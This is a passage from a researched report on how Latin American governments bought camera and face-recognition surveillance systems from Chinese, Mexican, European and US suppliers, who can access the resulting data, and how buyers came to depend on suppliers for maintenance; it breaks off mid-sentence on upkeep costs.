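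Cochabamba's problem is camera maintenance. After a street money changer was murdered in July 2026, police searched footage from the city's public cameras for the killer, but the images were blurred. Silva, Verduguez and Guzmán (2026) reported in *Informe revela que solo 30 de 528 cámaras de seguridad funcionan* that 30 of the 528 cameras worked, fewer than 6%. Neither Cochabamba nor Bermejo was on the list of cities for BOL-110's second phase, and nothing identifies these cameras as part of it.

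Paz's government has sought audits of other technology it inherited. In September 2026 it ordered a "deep audit" of B-SISA, the fuel-tag system that grew out of Article 49, after finding that officials used only 20% of its functions, according to eju.tv's *El B-SISA es usado al 20% de sus funcionalidades* (2026). In November the defence minister, Ernesto Justiniano, asked for international help with a technical audit of the country's radars. Erbol's *Gobierno prevé auditoría técnica a los radares para evaluar su funcionamiento* (2026) quotes him as wanting "a kind of verdict" on their condition. There is no sign of a similar audit of BOL-110 by the interior ministry or the state comptroller, under Paz or any of his predecessors.

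## Which other governments bought such systems, and from whom?

The same Chinese state company was the integrator for three national projects, ECU-911, VEN911 and BOL-110. Elsewhere in the region, many buyers were cities, provinces or single ministries, and they bought from a wide mix of local and foreign firms.

The 2021 survey by AlSur, a coalition of Latin American digital-rights groups, is dated but still the best guide to how these purchases began. Of the 38 face-recognition systems that Venturini and Garay describe, ten were in Chile, six in Brazil, five in Colombia and four in Argentina. Mexico, Panama, Paraguay and Costa Rica had three each, and Peru had one. Thirty of the 38 were for public security.

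Governments acquired these systems in different ways. Costa Rica and Tigre, a municipality near Buenos Aires, held public tenders. The city of Buenos Aires and the Mexican states of Coahuila and Aguascalientes each picked a supplier directly. China paid for a Huawei system in Panama as a gift. In Lima, the company Desarrollos Terrestres agreed with district councils to install cameras and a monitoring system in return for their help putting up telecoms networks.

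Local companies often held the contract, but most of them had not written the software. Buenos Aires hired an Argentine firm, Danaide, for $1.5 million, but the face-matching program apparently came from NTechLab, the Russian company that later supplied Rio. In Chile, researchers could identify the companies behind only one system, because public bodies were slow to answer their requests. Any count of suppliers by nationality is therefore incomplete.

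In 2015 Bogotá signed a $3.1 million agreement for cameras with face recognition on its bus network. The cameras could not recognise anyone because the system needed a database of photographs that did not exist. The city's watchdog charged two former officials with negligence for ignoring warnings about this.

AlSur published a new inventory in November 2025. For *Reconocimiento facial*, an article in the Argentine newspaper Clarín, Brodersen (2025) interviewed the people who compiled the inventory. They had rechecked the 38 old systems and added 45 new ones, for a total of 83 in 15 countries. The total includes systems that no longer run, such as the one a court suspended in Buenos Aires. Chile had the most active systems, followed by Brazil, the region's main destination for Chinese surveillance technology.

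The ranking probably reflects how AlSur counted. O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025) reports that a study found 376 active face-recognition projects in Brazil in April 2025, more than four times AlSur's total for the whole region. A team that relies on news reports, official documents and company data to cover 15 countries will miss many small-town purchases that a national study can find.

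### Chinese suppliers in Jujuy, Bahia and Coahuila

Jujuy, a province in the far north of Argentina with fewer than a million people, bought surveillance equipment from ZTE, which worked on Venezuela's homeland card. Reuters reported in 2019 that the deal was worth nearly $30 million and covered cameras, monitoring centres and telecoms equipment. AlSur told Brodersen that Argentina's foreign suppliers came from Cuba, Japan, France and Canada, and did not mention China. AlSur's inventory covers face recognition, so it can leave out a purchase mostly of cameras and telecoms equipment. It may therefore understate China's share of surveillance equipment as a whole.

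In Brazil, the state of Bahia began using face recognition at the end of 2018 with technology from Huawei. Its plans for the 2026 Carnival show that it still relies heavily on its cameras, but it is unclear how much of the current equipment comes from Huawei.

Coahuila, a Mexican state on the Texas border, chose Dahua, one of the two Chinese manufacturers that made many of Venezuela's street cameras. In 2019 the governor, Miguel Riquelme, was negotiating a five-year, $30 million contract for 1,100 cameras that would recognise faces and vehicles, according to Biometric Update's *Mexican state of Coahuila to deploy 1,100 cameras with facial recognition*. The state awarded the contract without a tender, for 600 million pesos (about $29.5 million). By 2021 the project was in a pilot phase, and Venturini and Garay put the number of cameras with face recognition at 300, in 11 cities, so either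 the plan shrank or most of the cameras were ordinary ones.

Riquelme said the cameras would check faces against the national criminal database and the records of the electoral institute, which issues photo identity cards to voters and so would cover almost every adult. His statement shows only that the state wanted this link. Dahua told the press it had "tropicalised" its algorithms to recognise the "Mexican phenotype". Venturini and Garay suggest that the company may have trained its software on Mexican faces, but a sales phrase is weak evidence of that.

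In 2020, during the Black Lives Matter protests in the United States, police used Coahuila's face recognition system to help US authorities find a couple suspected of arson who had fled to Mexico, according to a Texas Observer report republished by the Pulitzer Center. The US government had sanctioned Dahua in 2019 over its part in the repression of Muslims in China. In mid-2025 the state still had a few hundred cameras that could recognise faces.

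### São Paulo's monthly bill

São Paulo contracted for a service instead of buying cameras. For Smart Sampa, the city asked bidders to supply equipment and staff and to process and store the images, according to PRODAM, the city's technology company. A court briefly suspended the tender, which covered 20,000 cameras, but let it go ahead in May 2023, Agência Brasil's *São Paulo to have facial recognition cameras* (2023) reported.

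The winning bid was R$9.2 million (about $1.9 million) a month, according to Biometric Update's *$1.9M a month bid wins contract*. That works out to R$460 (about $95) per camera per month, including staff. The article names the bidder as PK9, a Brazilian consultancy, while PRODAM describes the contractor as a private consortium.

At that price, Smart Sampa would cost about R$110 million a year. O Jacaré reports at least R$160 million in public spending across all 376 Brazilian projects. Either São Paulo accounts for more than two-thirds of that total, or the total omits a lot of spending.

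The network has since grown. In August 2025 the city's publicity advertised 32,000 cameras with face identification and invited blocks of flats to connect their outdoor cameras (Prefeitura de São Paulo, 2025). The current total of about 40,000 includes private cameras. The guards use the system every day. They stopped 1,246 people with it in the six months to May 2025, according to Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Relatório Transparência Smart Sampa*, and slightly more in the next six months.

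São Paulo is now also selling the system, which PRODAM's *Ficha de produto Smart Sampa* offers to every other city in Brazil. A small city that bought it would be getting surveillance from another government and might never learn which companies made the parts.

### Seguritech, Mexico's integrator

Grupo Seguritech, Mexico's best-known builder of command centres, is a Mexican company. Shimon and Ariel Picker, a father and son, founded it in Mexico City in 1995 to sell home alarms. It installed its first video surveillance centre in 2004 and designed the country's first C5 in 2013. C5 is the usual Mexican name for a large command centre and comes from the Spanish words for command, control, computing, communication and citizen contact.

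For *A Mexican surveillance giant you've never heard of is now watching the US border*, Olivares (2026) requested Seguritech's contracts from every Mexican state and nine federal bodies. The replies showed state contracts worth over 21.8 billion pesos ($1.27 billion). Governments had hired the group to build or manage more than 188 command centres. At least nine states refused to answer, so the real totals are almost certainly higher. The group also operates under other names. An internal document lists 27 subsidiaries, and a search of procurement records for "Seguritech" will miss many of them.

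Seguritech's role is much like CEIEC's in Ecuador. It designs and builds the centre and buys or supplies the cameras, plate readers, drones and software. One of the Pickers said on television that the company looks for the best technologies "and we integrate them". The state therefore signs with a Mexican firm, which may pass part of the money on to foreign manufacturers. Karina Nohemi Martínez Meza, a researcher at Veracruzana University, told Olivares that many public databases do not give the cost per camera. A contract with Seguritech is thus poor evidence of where the equipment was made, and some of it could be Chinese.

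Its most ambitious project is the Plataforma Centinela in Chihuahua, another state on the US border. The platform's headquarters will be a 20-storey tower in Ciudad Juárez, with 13 smaller centres around the state. EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US civil liberties group, compiled the equipment list from figures that the governor gave Texas and from news reports:

| Equipment | Planned number |
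|---|---|
| Fixed cameras | 4,800 |
| Cameras that operators can turn and zoom | 3,065 |
| Licence-plate readers | 1,791 |
| Tablets for police | 2,000 |
| Drones | 74 |
| Mobile surveillance trailers | 40 |
| Anti-drone systems | 15 |

Officials and journalists usually cite a total of 10,000 cameras. The first two rows add up to 7,865, so the 10,000 apparently includes the plate readers. The plan also calls for face recognition, and the state's agreement with Texas provides for a link to Chihuahua's driving-licence registry, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

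The project costs 4.2 billion pesos, roughly $200 million. EFF reports that Chihuahua awarded it without competitive bidding and pays in quarterly instalments. The state police use the tower, cameras and drones, but Seguritech will own them until August 2027.

In May 2023 Chihuahua expected to finish installing the cameras by that December. Two years later, more than 90% of the movable cameras, nearly 85% of the fixed cameras and nearly 75% of the plate readers were installed. The tower was about three-quarters complete, and it was still under construction in October 2025. The state fined Seguritech close to a million pesos for the delays, about 0.025% of the contract's value. Police already use the installed cameras. State police said that plate readers and video had helped them arrest a suspect in the murder of a teacher in Juárez in May 2025.

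Chihuahua's security chief, Gilberto Loya, told Olivares that his office had talked to Chinese companies and other Mexican ones before choosing Seguritech, which he said had low prices, advanced technology and more projects around the country. His account is evidence that Chinese suppliers can lose to a local firm. His claim about price is hard to verify because there was no tender and the state has classified most information about the project until 2030.

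The group's record elsewhere gives some reason for caution. Michoacán cancelled a $35 million command-centre contract with one subsidiary, and press reports suggested the company had not delivered the promised material. Mexico's customs agency ended another contract in 2025 because of excessive costs, according to Mexican outlets. Federal prosecutors are investigating a $220 million contract for a centre in Reynosa, which the state of Tamaulipas signed with a subsidiary that was only a year old. In Sinaloa, only 17% of the cameras worked by the end of Seguritech's contract, according to Norte Digital, a Juárez news outlet that EFF cites.

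The most politically damaging case comes from Guanajuato, a major Seguritech client. After leaving office, a former governor moved into a Texas house registered to a former Seguritech executive. President Claudia Sheinbaum said this would be corruption if proven. The current state government, which belongs to the former governor's party, closed its investigation in January 2026 and said there was no conflict of interest. Seguritech says auditors found nothing improper in its Guanajuato contracts, and that in 30 years it has met all its obligations and never faced a lawsuit or criminal sanction. But EFF writes that the company has faced court cases.

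Seguritech's work near the border has drawn interest from the United States. Chihuahua's governor, Maru Campos, signed a security agreement with Texas in April 2022 and said that Texas would "have eyes on this side of the border". Loya has since said that Texas officials have no login and must go through his staff. The Texas Observer obtained one local police report that mentions Centinela. It concerned a stolen Toyota that the manufacturer had already located by GPS.

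Companies affiliated with Seguritech have registered at least four businesses in Texas and Delaware since 2016, and the group set up two more US entities in 2025. It also has a subsidiary in Brazil, and in 2021 it won a $14.4 million contract to put surveillance equipment along Colombian highways. The US registrations show that Seguritech wants American customers, but not that it has won contracts to watch the border from the US side.

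### How far the market is Chinese

Venturini and Garay's survey gives prices for enough contracts to compare suppliers from different countries. The sums are in US dollars:

| Supplier's country | Company | System | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Dahua | Coahuila's cameras | 29.5 million |
| China | Huawei | Panama's C2 security and emergency centre | 9.3 million, paid by China |
| Canada | General Dynamics Mission Systems | Panama's main airport and national operations centre | 4.8 million and 27.5 million |
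| South Korea and US | Hanwha and Intelligent Security Systems | Mexico City's wholesale market, with Mexico's Telmex | 9.7 million |
| France | IDEMIA | Costa Rica's identity-card system, with partners | 3.7 million |
| Spain and France | Herta and IDEMIA | Colombian police identification database, as subcontractors | Part of 2.9 million |
| Russia | NTechLab | Buenos Aires, through Danaide | 1.5 million |
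| Japan | NEC | Tigre | 0.5 million |

Panama's contracts with the Canadian arm of General Dynamics, a US defence company, were worth more than three times Huawei's system there and slightly more than Dahua's contract in Coahuila. The prices are not strictly comparable, since some cover buildings, cameras and maintenance while others cover mainly software. Still, they show that governments were spending large sums on systems from companies outside China.

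Chinese companies are strongest in street cameras and complete safe-city platforms, while European firms are stronger in identity databases. IDEMIA had contracts in at least four countries, and by 2021 it had supplied Colombia's civil registry for more than ten years. IDEMIA and the Cuban company Datys also supplied Argentina's federal biometric system. Because such databases determine how many people a camera system can identify, the European share of the market deserves at least as much attention as the Chinese cameras.

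Argentina's security ministry bought a licence for Clearview AI, a US service that compares a photograph with its own database of billions of face images collected from the internet. Police can use it to search for someone who appears in no government file. The ministry also bought drones and a licence for Maltego, a program that maps links between people from social media and other open sources. Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026) puts the ministry's purchases of surveillance technology in 2024 and 2025 at at least $1.2 million. That is about 4% of what Coahuila paid Dahua, which shows that a contract's price is a poor measure of its effect on privacy.

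Foreign firms also sell spyware, which takes data from a target's phone. Mexico was the first government to buy Pegasus from Israel's NSO Group, and used it against journalists and activists. Several Mexican states bought similar programs from Italy's Hacking Team through SYM Servicios Integrales, which later built Aguascalientes's camera centre.

### Smaller contracts and less scrutiny

China rarely finances projects like ECU-911 any more. In 2026 the US journal *Foreign Affairs* argued that China had moved from huge national projects to what Beijing calls "small but beautiful" ones, because large projects had become too expensive for it and too likely to provoke opposition. Infobae's *El régimen chino en América Latina se vuelca a contratos locales* (2026) summarises the argument. Chinese development lending to the region fell from almost $25 billion in 2010 to an average of $1.3 billion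 a year, but Chinese companies still invested $8.5 billion there in 2024. Much Chinese activity now consists of equipment sales, purchases of existing businesses, donations, training and maintenance contracts, often with a province or a city.

Small deals are harder to trace. Bolivia's legislature had to pass a law for each of the two loans behind BOL-110, and the laws are public. A mayor who buys 50 cameras may need only a signature from the council. If the cameras are a gift, the city has no reason to hold a tender, and rival suppliers have no reason to complain. Training leaves little public record, and a maintenance contract extends an earlier government's decision. Conventional investment statistics omit many of these transactions, and some contracts have confidentiality clauses.

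Foreign Affairs argues that the deals each seem minor but together make local governments dependent on Chinese suppliers. In its example from Jujuy, an exchange between Chinese and Argentine geological agencies led to a formal partnership to study the province's salt flats, and a Chinese company later took a majority stake in a lithium project there. This sequence is suggestive, but it does not show that ZTE's cameras helped bring about the partnership or the investment.

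For surveillance, the shift to small local contracts was also more gradual than the lending figures imply. Foreign Affairs dates it to the early 2020s, but Huawei's system in Panama was running in 2018, and Jujuy and Coahuila were dealing with Chinese firms by 2019. Local purchases and national projects coexisted for years, until large loans became rare and small contracts became the main route. Nobody has a reliable total for those contracts, so it is unclear whether Chinese camera sales have risen or fallen.

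China builds ties with police forces directly. *La influencia y el involucramiento de China en América Latina* (Ellis 2026) describes donations of trucks and motorcycles, training in China for Latin American officers, and regular visits. Evan Ellis, an American specialist who writes about China as a threat to US security, believes these contacts give Beijing influence and openings for espionage. They also help sell equipment, since a police chief who has trained on one company's products is likely to ask for them again.

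Local politicians have their own reasons to buy these systems. The region's homicide rate is about 20 per 100,000 people, three times the world average. Besides fear of crime, *Regulating facial recognition in Latin America* (Caeiro, 2022) points to skilful marketing by companies, many of them foreign, and to officials' faith in technical solutions. This explanation fits São Paulo and Chihuahua as well as Coahuila, and it doesn't assume that the Chinese government planned the sales.

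Contracts with non-Chinese companies have also avoided scrutiny. In October 2023 Paraguay's sports ministry signed a $1.73 million agreement with ITTI for face recognition at football stadiums, months before the country had a law allowing it. Journalists learned the price only through freedom of information requests, according to *Con mi Cara No*, a campaign by the Paraguayan digital-rights group TEDIC. Mexico City's adoption of a Dahua system for traffic fines in 2025 drew similar complaints. Mexico Business News' *Video surveillance* mentions concerns about security flaws and a lack of audits.

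## Who can see the data, and can the supplier reach it?

The name on a contract shows who sold a surveillance system, but it reveals very little about who can view the recordings. Saying that a government or company "controls" the data could mean any of four things.

Legal ownership is the right, assigned by law or contract, to decide what happens to the data. Physical custody means keeping the servers in one's own building. Administrator rights let someone use the software to create accounts, change permissions, copy records and often delete the evidence of these actions. An officer has practical access if he can see the video on his screen, whether or not the law allows it. A ministry can own every recording and keep the servers in its own building while a contractor's engineer has the only administrator password.

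| Kind of control | Ecuador (ECU-911) | Venezuela (Patria and VEN911) | Bolivia (BOL-110) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal ownership | The state, presumably; contract terms unknown | Patria: passed to Cantv in 2017. VEN911: terms unknown | Unknown |
| Custody of servers | ECU-911, apparently in its own centres | Patria: Cantv in 2018, now unclear. VEN911: probably its command centres | Unknown, probably the police |
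| Administrator rights | Presumably ECU-911 staff; CEIEC's present rights unknown | Patria: ZTE staff probably had some in 2018. VEN911: unknown | Unknown |
| Police and intelligence access | Confirmed for both | Police confirmed, intelligence very likely | Police confirmed, intelligence unknown |

Administrator rights matter most to whether a supplier can reach the data, but the least is known about them. The question is more complicated in Venezuela because the ruling party registered Patria's web domain, and the holder of a domain decides which server its visitors reach.

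### Five routes for a supplier

Remote maintenance is the most common way a supplier can reach the data. The supplier keeps an account on the buyer's system so its engineers can fix faults without travelling, and an account that can repair a database can usually read it too. The support contract should list these accounts. Login records would show when someone used each account and from what network address, provided the buyer keeps a copy the supplier cannot edit.

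Files leaked in 2025 from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells internet censorship systems to governments, suggest how a supplier can reach its clients' data. According to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025), a researcher from the group InterSecLab found that Geedge relied on employees in China to manage its systems remotely. The researcher also found that students at MesaLab, a laboratory of the state-owned Chinese Academy of Sciences, received data on the clients' internet users.

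Benson and Goldstein (2026), in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, read the leak differently. They write that Chinese-built systems abroad create the potential for backdoor access to data, but that the Geedge documents "do not show this is happening". Part of the disagreement may be over the word "backdoor", because an engineer who logs in through an account the client knows about is not using one. That does not account for the claim about MesaLab, which would mean that clients' data reached a Chinese state laboratory. The two accounts name Kazakhstan, Myanmar, Pakistan and Ethiopia as foreign clients. Geedge's systems also monitor internet traffic, so the leak is evidence of what one Chinese supplier did elsewhere, not of what CEIEC did in Quito or Caracas.

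Without any connection to China, engineers on site can read records at a terminal in the buyer's building and, if nobody stops them, copy files to a disk. Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane found that in Ecuador, CEIEC's technicians made the changes to ECU-911's software at the request and under the supervision of Ecuadorian staff. That arrangement ended with the support contract in December 2018. Entry records for the server rooms and database logs of each search and export would show what visiting engineers did.

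Staff can also move from the operator to the supplier. Officials told Ecuador's National Assembly that CEIEC had hired several former ECU-911 technicians at higher salaries, according to *The Weight of China in Ecuador*, an article in US Southern Command's magazine *Diálogo Américas*. The technicians took their knowledge of the system with them. They would also have kept their access if ECU-911 had failed to close their accounts, but nobody has alleged that.

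With a cloud service, the supplier may hold the data from the start. The contract should specify where the servers are, who holds the encryption keys and which of the supplier's employees can open a customer's files. A product's name is not a reliable guide to these details. For example, ZTE's "Government Cloud", which Azpúrua and Puyosa believe underlies VEN911, could run entirely on machines in Venezuela.

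Manufacturers could also reach the data through firmware, the software built into a camera or recorder. An update replaces some or all of the firmware and could add an instruction to send video elsewhere. A laboratory can compare the update file with a copy it has already inspected, then record everything the camera sends before and after installation. But a manufacturer could give an altered file to a single customer, so a clean test in one city does not rule out altered firmware on the same camera model in another.

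The last route is a flaw that the supplier knows about and the buyer doesn't. Hikvision and Dahua, whose cameras are common in Venezuela, both have a record of serious flaws. In 2021 a researcher reported a flaw in many Hikvision products that let an attacker take full control without a password, and Hikvision issued corrected firmware that September. The same year, Dahua disclosed flaws that let attackers get past the login on some of its cameras. Independent testing can find such flaws, and firewall records may show that someone used one.

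Once a flaw of this kind is public, any competent hacker can use it, including those with no connection to China, and a city that never updates its cameras stays exposed. The attacker must still be able to reach the device, so a camera on a closed fibre network is much harder to attack than one connected to the internet. No public network plan shows which type of network VEN911 or BOL-110 uses.

### ZTE's team inside Cantv

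The best-documented case of a supplier working close to the data is in Venezuela, and involves the homeland card's database rather than the cameras. Four current and former employees of Cantv, the state telephone company, told Reuters that a ZTE team was working inside the special unit that managed the database.

According to the Reuters investigation, reprinted in the Taipei Times, the Mexico-based company Soltein transferred ownership of the data to Cantv in July 2017, two months after activists broke into the database. About a dozen ZTE developers then began to increase the database's capacity and improve its security. Cantv moved the records to servers that ZTE had sold to Venezuela, and ZTE installed storage units made by the US company Dell. Dell said that it knew of no sale to Cantv and that it did not sell equipment to ZTE in Venezuela.

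Developers who expand and secure a live database normally need high-level access to at least part of it. ZTE's team could therefore probably read personal records, which at the time included party membership, medical history and whether someone had voted. This is an inference from the type of work. The developers might have worked on a copy without real names, or Cantv staff might have entered the sensitive commands themselves, but neither seems likely in a unit that was repairing its security after a break-in.

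Several more serious claims remain unproven. The investigation does not report that ZTE's staff copied the records, that the company's offices in China could log in, or that any Chinese agency received data. The reporting is from 2018, so it cannot show whether the team is still there. Cantv's list of accounts, the database's logs and records of network traffic leaving the building would settle most of these questions.

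ZTE denied having any role in collecting or using the data, but that denial does not address whether its engineers could see it. The question is fair because ZTE's largest shareholder is a Chinese state company, though state ownership is not evidence of what a dozen developers did in Caracas.

ZTE was also helping to build six emergency response centres to monitor Venezuela's main cities, according to a 2015 press release, and current and former employees told Reuters that in 2016 ZTE began centralising video surveillance around the country. This is better evidence of ZTE's part in the camera network than the product pages that Azpúrua and Puyosa rely on, but it does not establish that ZTE connected the cameras to the homeland card.

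The Venezuelan activists are the only people known to have taken data from the card's database without permission, and they did so before the database moved to ZTE's servers. Their leader called the break-in "extremely simple". ZTE's work may well have made the records safer from outsiders while giving its own staff a way to see them.

### Does the data go to Beijing?

The argument that Chinese suppliers pass data to their government usually starts with Chinese law. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law, in force since June 2017, requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep what they learn about it secret. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask for that help. A company that refused could expect little protection from the courts, which answer to the Communist Party.

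The two articles create a broad duty to help when an agency asks, which is worrying enough for a foreign buyer. Diálogo Américas' *China’s Digital Invasion in Latin America* overstates this duty in saying that the law makes all Chinese companies hand over the data they collect. The articles contain no such standing order. A company's denial is weak evidence, because the secrecy clause would make it deny having helped even if it had.

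A company can hand over only data it holds or can reach, so the law matters only if one of the five routes is open. Diálogo's article does not address whether one is. It describes Huawei cameras in Campinas and in at least 78 cities in Bahia that feed one central computer system, then reports that "many experts" believe the data ends up in Beijing. Centralising the video lets more Brazilian officials see it but does not send it abroad.

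The magazine's article on Ecuador has a similar gap. Henry Ziemer, a researcher at CSIS, told the magazine that China's "overall level of access and control remains virtually intact" even if different Ecuadorian agencies take charge of the data. The same article reports that CEIEC's maintenance contract was never renewed, which should have ended the company's most obvious means of access. Without an outside audit, nobody can rule out that CEIEC kept a hidden account. Autonomía Digital argues that ECU-911's closed software prevents such audits, although ECU-911 officials say they received the source code.

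Some evidence comes from other regions. In 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that servers in the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China had built, had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. Technicians reportedly became suspicious because the network was busiest between midnight and two in the morning, when the offices were empty. China called the story absurd. The Perth USAsia Centre's *Surveillance for sale* reports that South Korea's military removed more than 1,300 cameras, which it says Hikvision made, after finding that they could transmit footage to a server in China. The finding does not establish that the cameras had sent any footage.

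No public evidence known by late 2026 shows a bulk transfer of data to China from ECU-911, VEN911, BOL-110 or Patria. How reassuring that is depends on the type of data, as a rough calculation shows. VEN911's annual report counted just over 4,200 active cameras in November 2026. If each produces two megabits of compressed video a second, copying all of it would take

4,200 × 2 = 8,400 megabits per second,

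or about 90 terabytes a day. With the 7,000 cameras that the interior minister claimed in December 2025, it would be about 150 terabytes. Network engineers would be likely to notice that much traffic leaving the country. Text records are far smaller. At 10 kilobytes per person, a file on 18 million cardholders comes to 180 gigabytes, which fits on a portable disk. The lack of evidence is therefore a fairly good reason to doubt that China receives all the video. It is a much weaker reason to think that nobody ever copied the homeland card's records, or a short clip of one person.

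In September 2026 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, reported that Venezuela had signed an agreement to acquire Chinese AI systems for surveillance. In *Warning signals* (2026), ASPI expects these to include large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Such models can sort and summarise far more text than human analysts could read. Infobae's *Un informe reveló cómo Venezuela busca sumar inteligencia artificial china* (2026) identifies the agreement as a July 2025 memorandum with the company iFlytek. Delcy Rodríguez, then vice-president, negotiated it. iFlytek has been under US sanctions since 2019 and supplies language models for China's censorship and court systems.

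Nobody has built the system yet, and a memorandum is weaker evidence than a supply contract. ASPI is mainly concerned about what Venezuela's own government would do with the technology. But if the project goes ahead and the model runs on iFlytek's servers, officials will send the company every document and name they ask the model to analyse. Running the model on Venezuelan servers would avoid this. Infobae writes that the agreement covers "sovereign" AI, which suggests local servers, but only the technical terms could confirm this.

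### American companies and American law

US law also applies to data that American companies hold abroad. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider of communications or cloud services that is subject to US jurisdiction must comply with a valid legal demand for data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the servers are in another country. Investigators generally need a judge's warrant to obtain the content of messages or files, and the provider can challenge the warrant in court.

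US intelligence agencies have had wider powers. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008 and must renew periodically, lets them compel US providers to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the general procedures, but no judge approves each target. Documents leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, a former contractor, showed the National Security Agency collecting data from major US internet companies under this power. The public evidence that the US government has used its law to obtain foreigners' data from companies is therefore stronger than the evidence that the Chinese government has used its own on Latin American camera systems.

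The important difference between the two countries is in the limits on government demands for data. American companies can challenge a demand before independent judges, and some have done so publicly. A Chinese company has no comparable protection, and outsiders are unlikely to hear of the request. The difference is smaller for someone in Quito or La Paz than for an American, because US law protects foreigners abroad much less than it protects US citizens.

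The test for Chinese suppliers applies to American ones too. Hewlett Packard sold storage for ECU-911, and Dell made storage units for the homeland card's database, but a manufacturer doesn't hold a customer's files just because it made the disks. The answer is less clear for IBM Watson, which Ecuador's intelligence service used for its daily analysis. If the service used Watson through IBM's cloud, IBM held the material and a US order might have forced the company to hand it over, which probably wasn't possible if Watson ran on the agency's own servers. Argentina's security ministry bought a licence for Clearview AI, an online service, so police who run a search normally send the suspect's photograph to an American company.

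### Access by the buyers' own services

The evidence that local security services can see the data is much better. Ecuador's intelligence service, SENAIN, confirmed that it had access to ECU-911's video, as described earlier. President Moreno said in April 2019 that Correa's government had "perversely" used the system for espionage, according to Flores, though Moreno was by then Correa's enemy. Autonomía Digital also says internal investigations found that ECU-911 had monitored opposition figures and journalists under Correa, but it does not identify the investigations.

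Azpúrua and Puyosa report that Venezuela's VEN911 appears to work as a hub whose feeds are available to the interior ministry, the intelligence service SEBIN and military counterintelligence. Intelligence officials told them that its headquarters in Plaza Venezuela receives live video from Caracas's main avenues and highways. Security officials said they kept recordings for 90 days to six months, so an agent who becomes interested in someone can look for where that person went a month earlier.

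According to an internal Cantv presentation from 2017 described by Reuters, the homeland card's system could pass information to ministries to help them "generate statistics and take decisions". Government offices later sent Cantv lists of employees to check who had voted, so the evidence goes beyond what was technically possible.

This difference in evidence has practical causes. A police force needs many operators to use a camera network, and some of them eventually talk to reporters. Ministers show footage on television to win credit or frighten people. People the police arrest or threaten can describe what happened to them. A foreign intelligence agency would need only a few people with passwords, would have good reason to keep its access secret, and might never act on the data in a way that the people under surveillance noticed.

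The government that buys a system also holds most of the records that could show whether the supplier has accessed the data, and it has reasons not to publish them. Disclosing foreign logins would mean admitting that it had failed to protect its citizens' data, and releasing the full access log would reveal what its own agents had watched. Foreign access could therefore be more common than the public record suggests. But a Venezuelan protester has more immediate reason to fear SEBIN, the country's intelligence service, than an analyst in Beijing, because SEBIN can arrest him.

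Access can also spread among local officials when no spy agency is involved. Azpúrua and Puyosa found that in Chacao, the opposition-run municipality in Caracas, the mayor, other officials and political figures can watch the cameras live on their tablets. The municipality could find out who had misused the video only if each person had a separate login and it kept a record of what each one watched.

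## Who maintains and updates the systems, and can a government change supplier?

The outside engineers who can see a surveillance system's data are often the only people who can repair it. Closing their accounts protects the data, but the government may have no staff of its own who can fix the software. This is supplier dependence, meaning the buyer cannot repair, change or replace the system at reasonable cost without the company that sold it.

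### How buyers become dependent

The main obstacle to changing supplier is the central software. In a safe-city platform, one program takes emergency calls, shows the video and helps staff send out patrols, and every other part has to exchange data with it. If the integrator keeps the program's code secret, only the integrator can correct errors or add functions. If the program stores video and call histories in its own format, a new supplier has to decode that format or do without the old records.

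Cameras are easier to replace if they follow a shared standard such as ONVIF, which lets equipment from different makers exchange video, but functions like face matching may still work only with the same maker's recorder. Manufacturers also stop producing spare parts for old models. Some software licences expire, and by then the buyer relies on the product and has little room to bargain over renewal.

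Training can leave the same gap if it covers only how to operate a system. Staff learn to steer a camera or send an ambulance, but not to rebuild a failed server.

A tied loan can commit a government to a supplier before it has tried the product. China's loan for ECU-911 required Ecuador to hire CEIEC. According to AidData, CEIEC finished the first phase in early December 2011, and Ecuador signed the contract for the second on 23 December. The first centre opened in February 2012, so Ecuador had ordered the second phase before any centre was taking calls.

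### Source code without engineers

A former director of Ecuador's ECU-911 told Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane that CEIEC had handed over the platform's source code, the text that programmers write and edit. Ecuadorians could in principle have used it to continue developing the platform without CEIEC. But the undersecretary serving at ECU-911 in 2022 said that they had never modified the code themselves and that CEIEC's technicians made every change.

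The code alone was not enough to maintain the system. For example, a manufacturer might discontinue a camera and its replacement might send video in a slightly different way, leaving operators with a blank screen. A programmer would first have to find and understand the relevant part of a very large program. To turn her edited code into working software, she would need the same tools and outside components that CEIEC used, some of which may need their own licences. She would also need a spare copy of the system for testing, because a mistake on the live one could cut off emergency calls. Someone would then have to install the new version in 16 centres and be on call in case it failed at night. If CEIEC had changed the software after handing over the code, the programmer's copy might not match the version in use.

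Ecuador had few people who could maintain and update the system. Training covered only how to operate it, and Ecuadorian companies had very little part in installing the technology. Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane conclude that CEIEC passed on little or none of the knowledge needed to update the system.

CEIEC's support ended in December 2018 after officials refused to renew it because they thought the company had raised its price arbitrarily. The two researchers infer that CEIEC was trying to profit from Ecuador's dependence on its software. That is plausible, but they interviewed only the buyer's side and give no figure for the price. Older equipment also costs more to support, so the increase may have been partly justified.

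The undersecretary said that updating ECU-911 without CEIEC would mean replacing all of its equipment. Later events suggest that this was too pessimistic. In March 2023, more than four years after CEIEC's support ended, Quito's city government supplied 250 new cameras to replace old ones among the 706 that ECU-911 controlled in the city, according to *En Quito, 250 cámaras obsoletas de videovigilancia serán reemplazadas* (2023), a report by the Ecuadorian news site Primicias.

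ECU-911's own account of 2024, the *Informe preliminar rendición de cuentas planta central 2024* (2025), lists other changes without mentioning CEIEC. Azuay province got five roadside "security portals" with cameras that read number plates and identify faces. Staff connected new statistical displays directly to ECU-911's database and updated its phone app. They also nearly finished a program for tracking faulty cameras, including those that no longer turn or that show only a blue screen.

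Ecuador could therefore replace cameras and add tools around the platform. It depended on CEIEC mainly for the central program, which is the hardest part to replace. The original system already used American storage from Hewlett Packard, and Ecuador could in principle buy new storage without going through CEIEC.

### What upkeep has cost

Quito's cameras have a useful life of four years, according to Primicias. If that holds nationally, a network of 6,400 cameras needs

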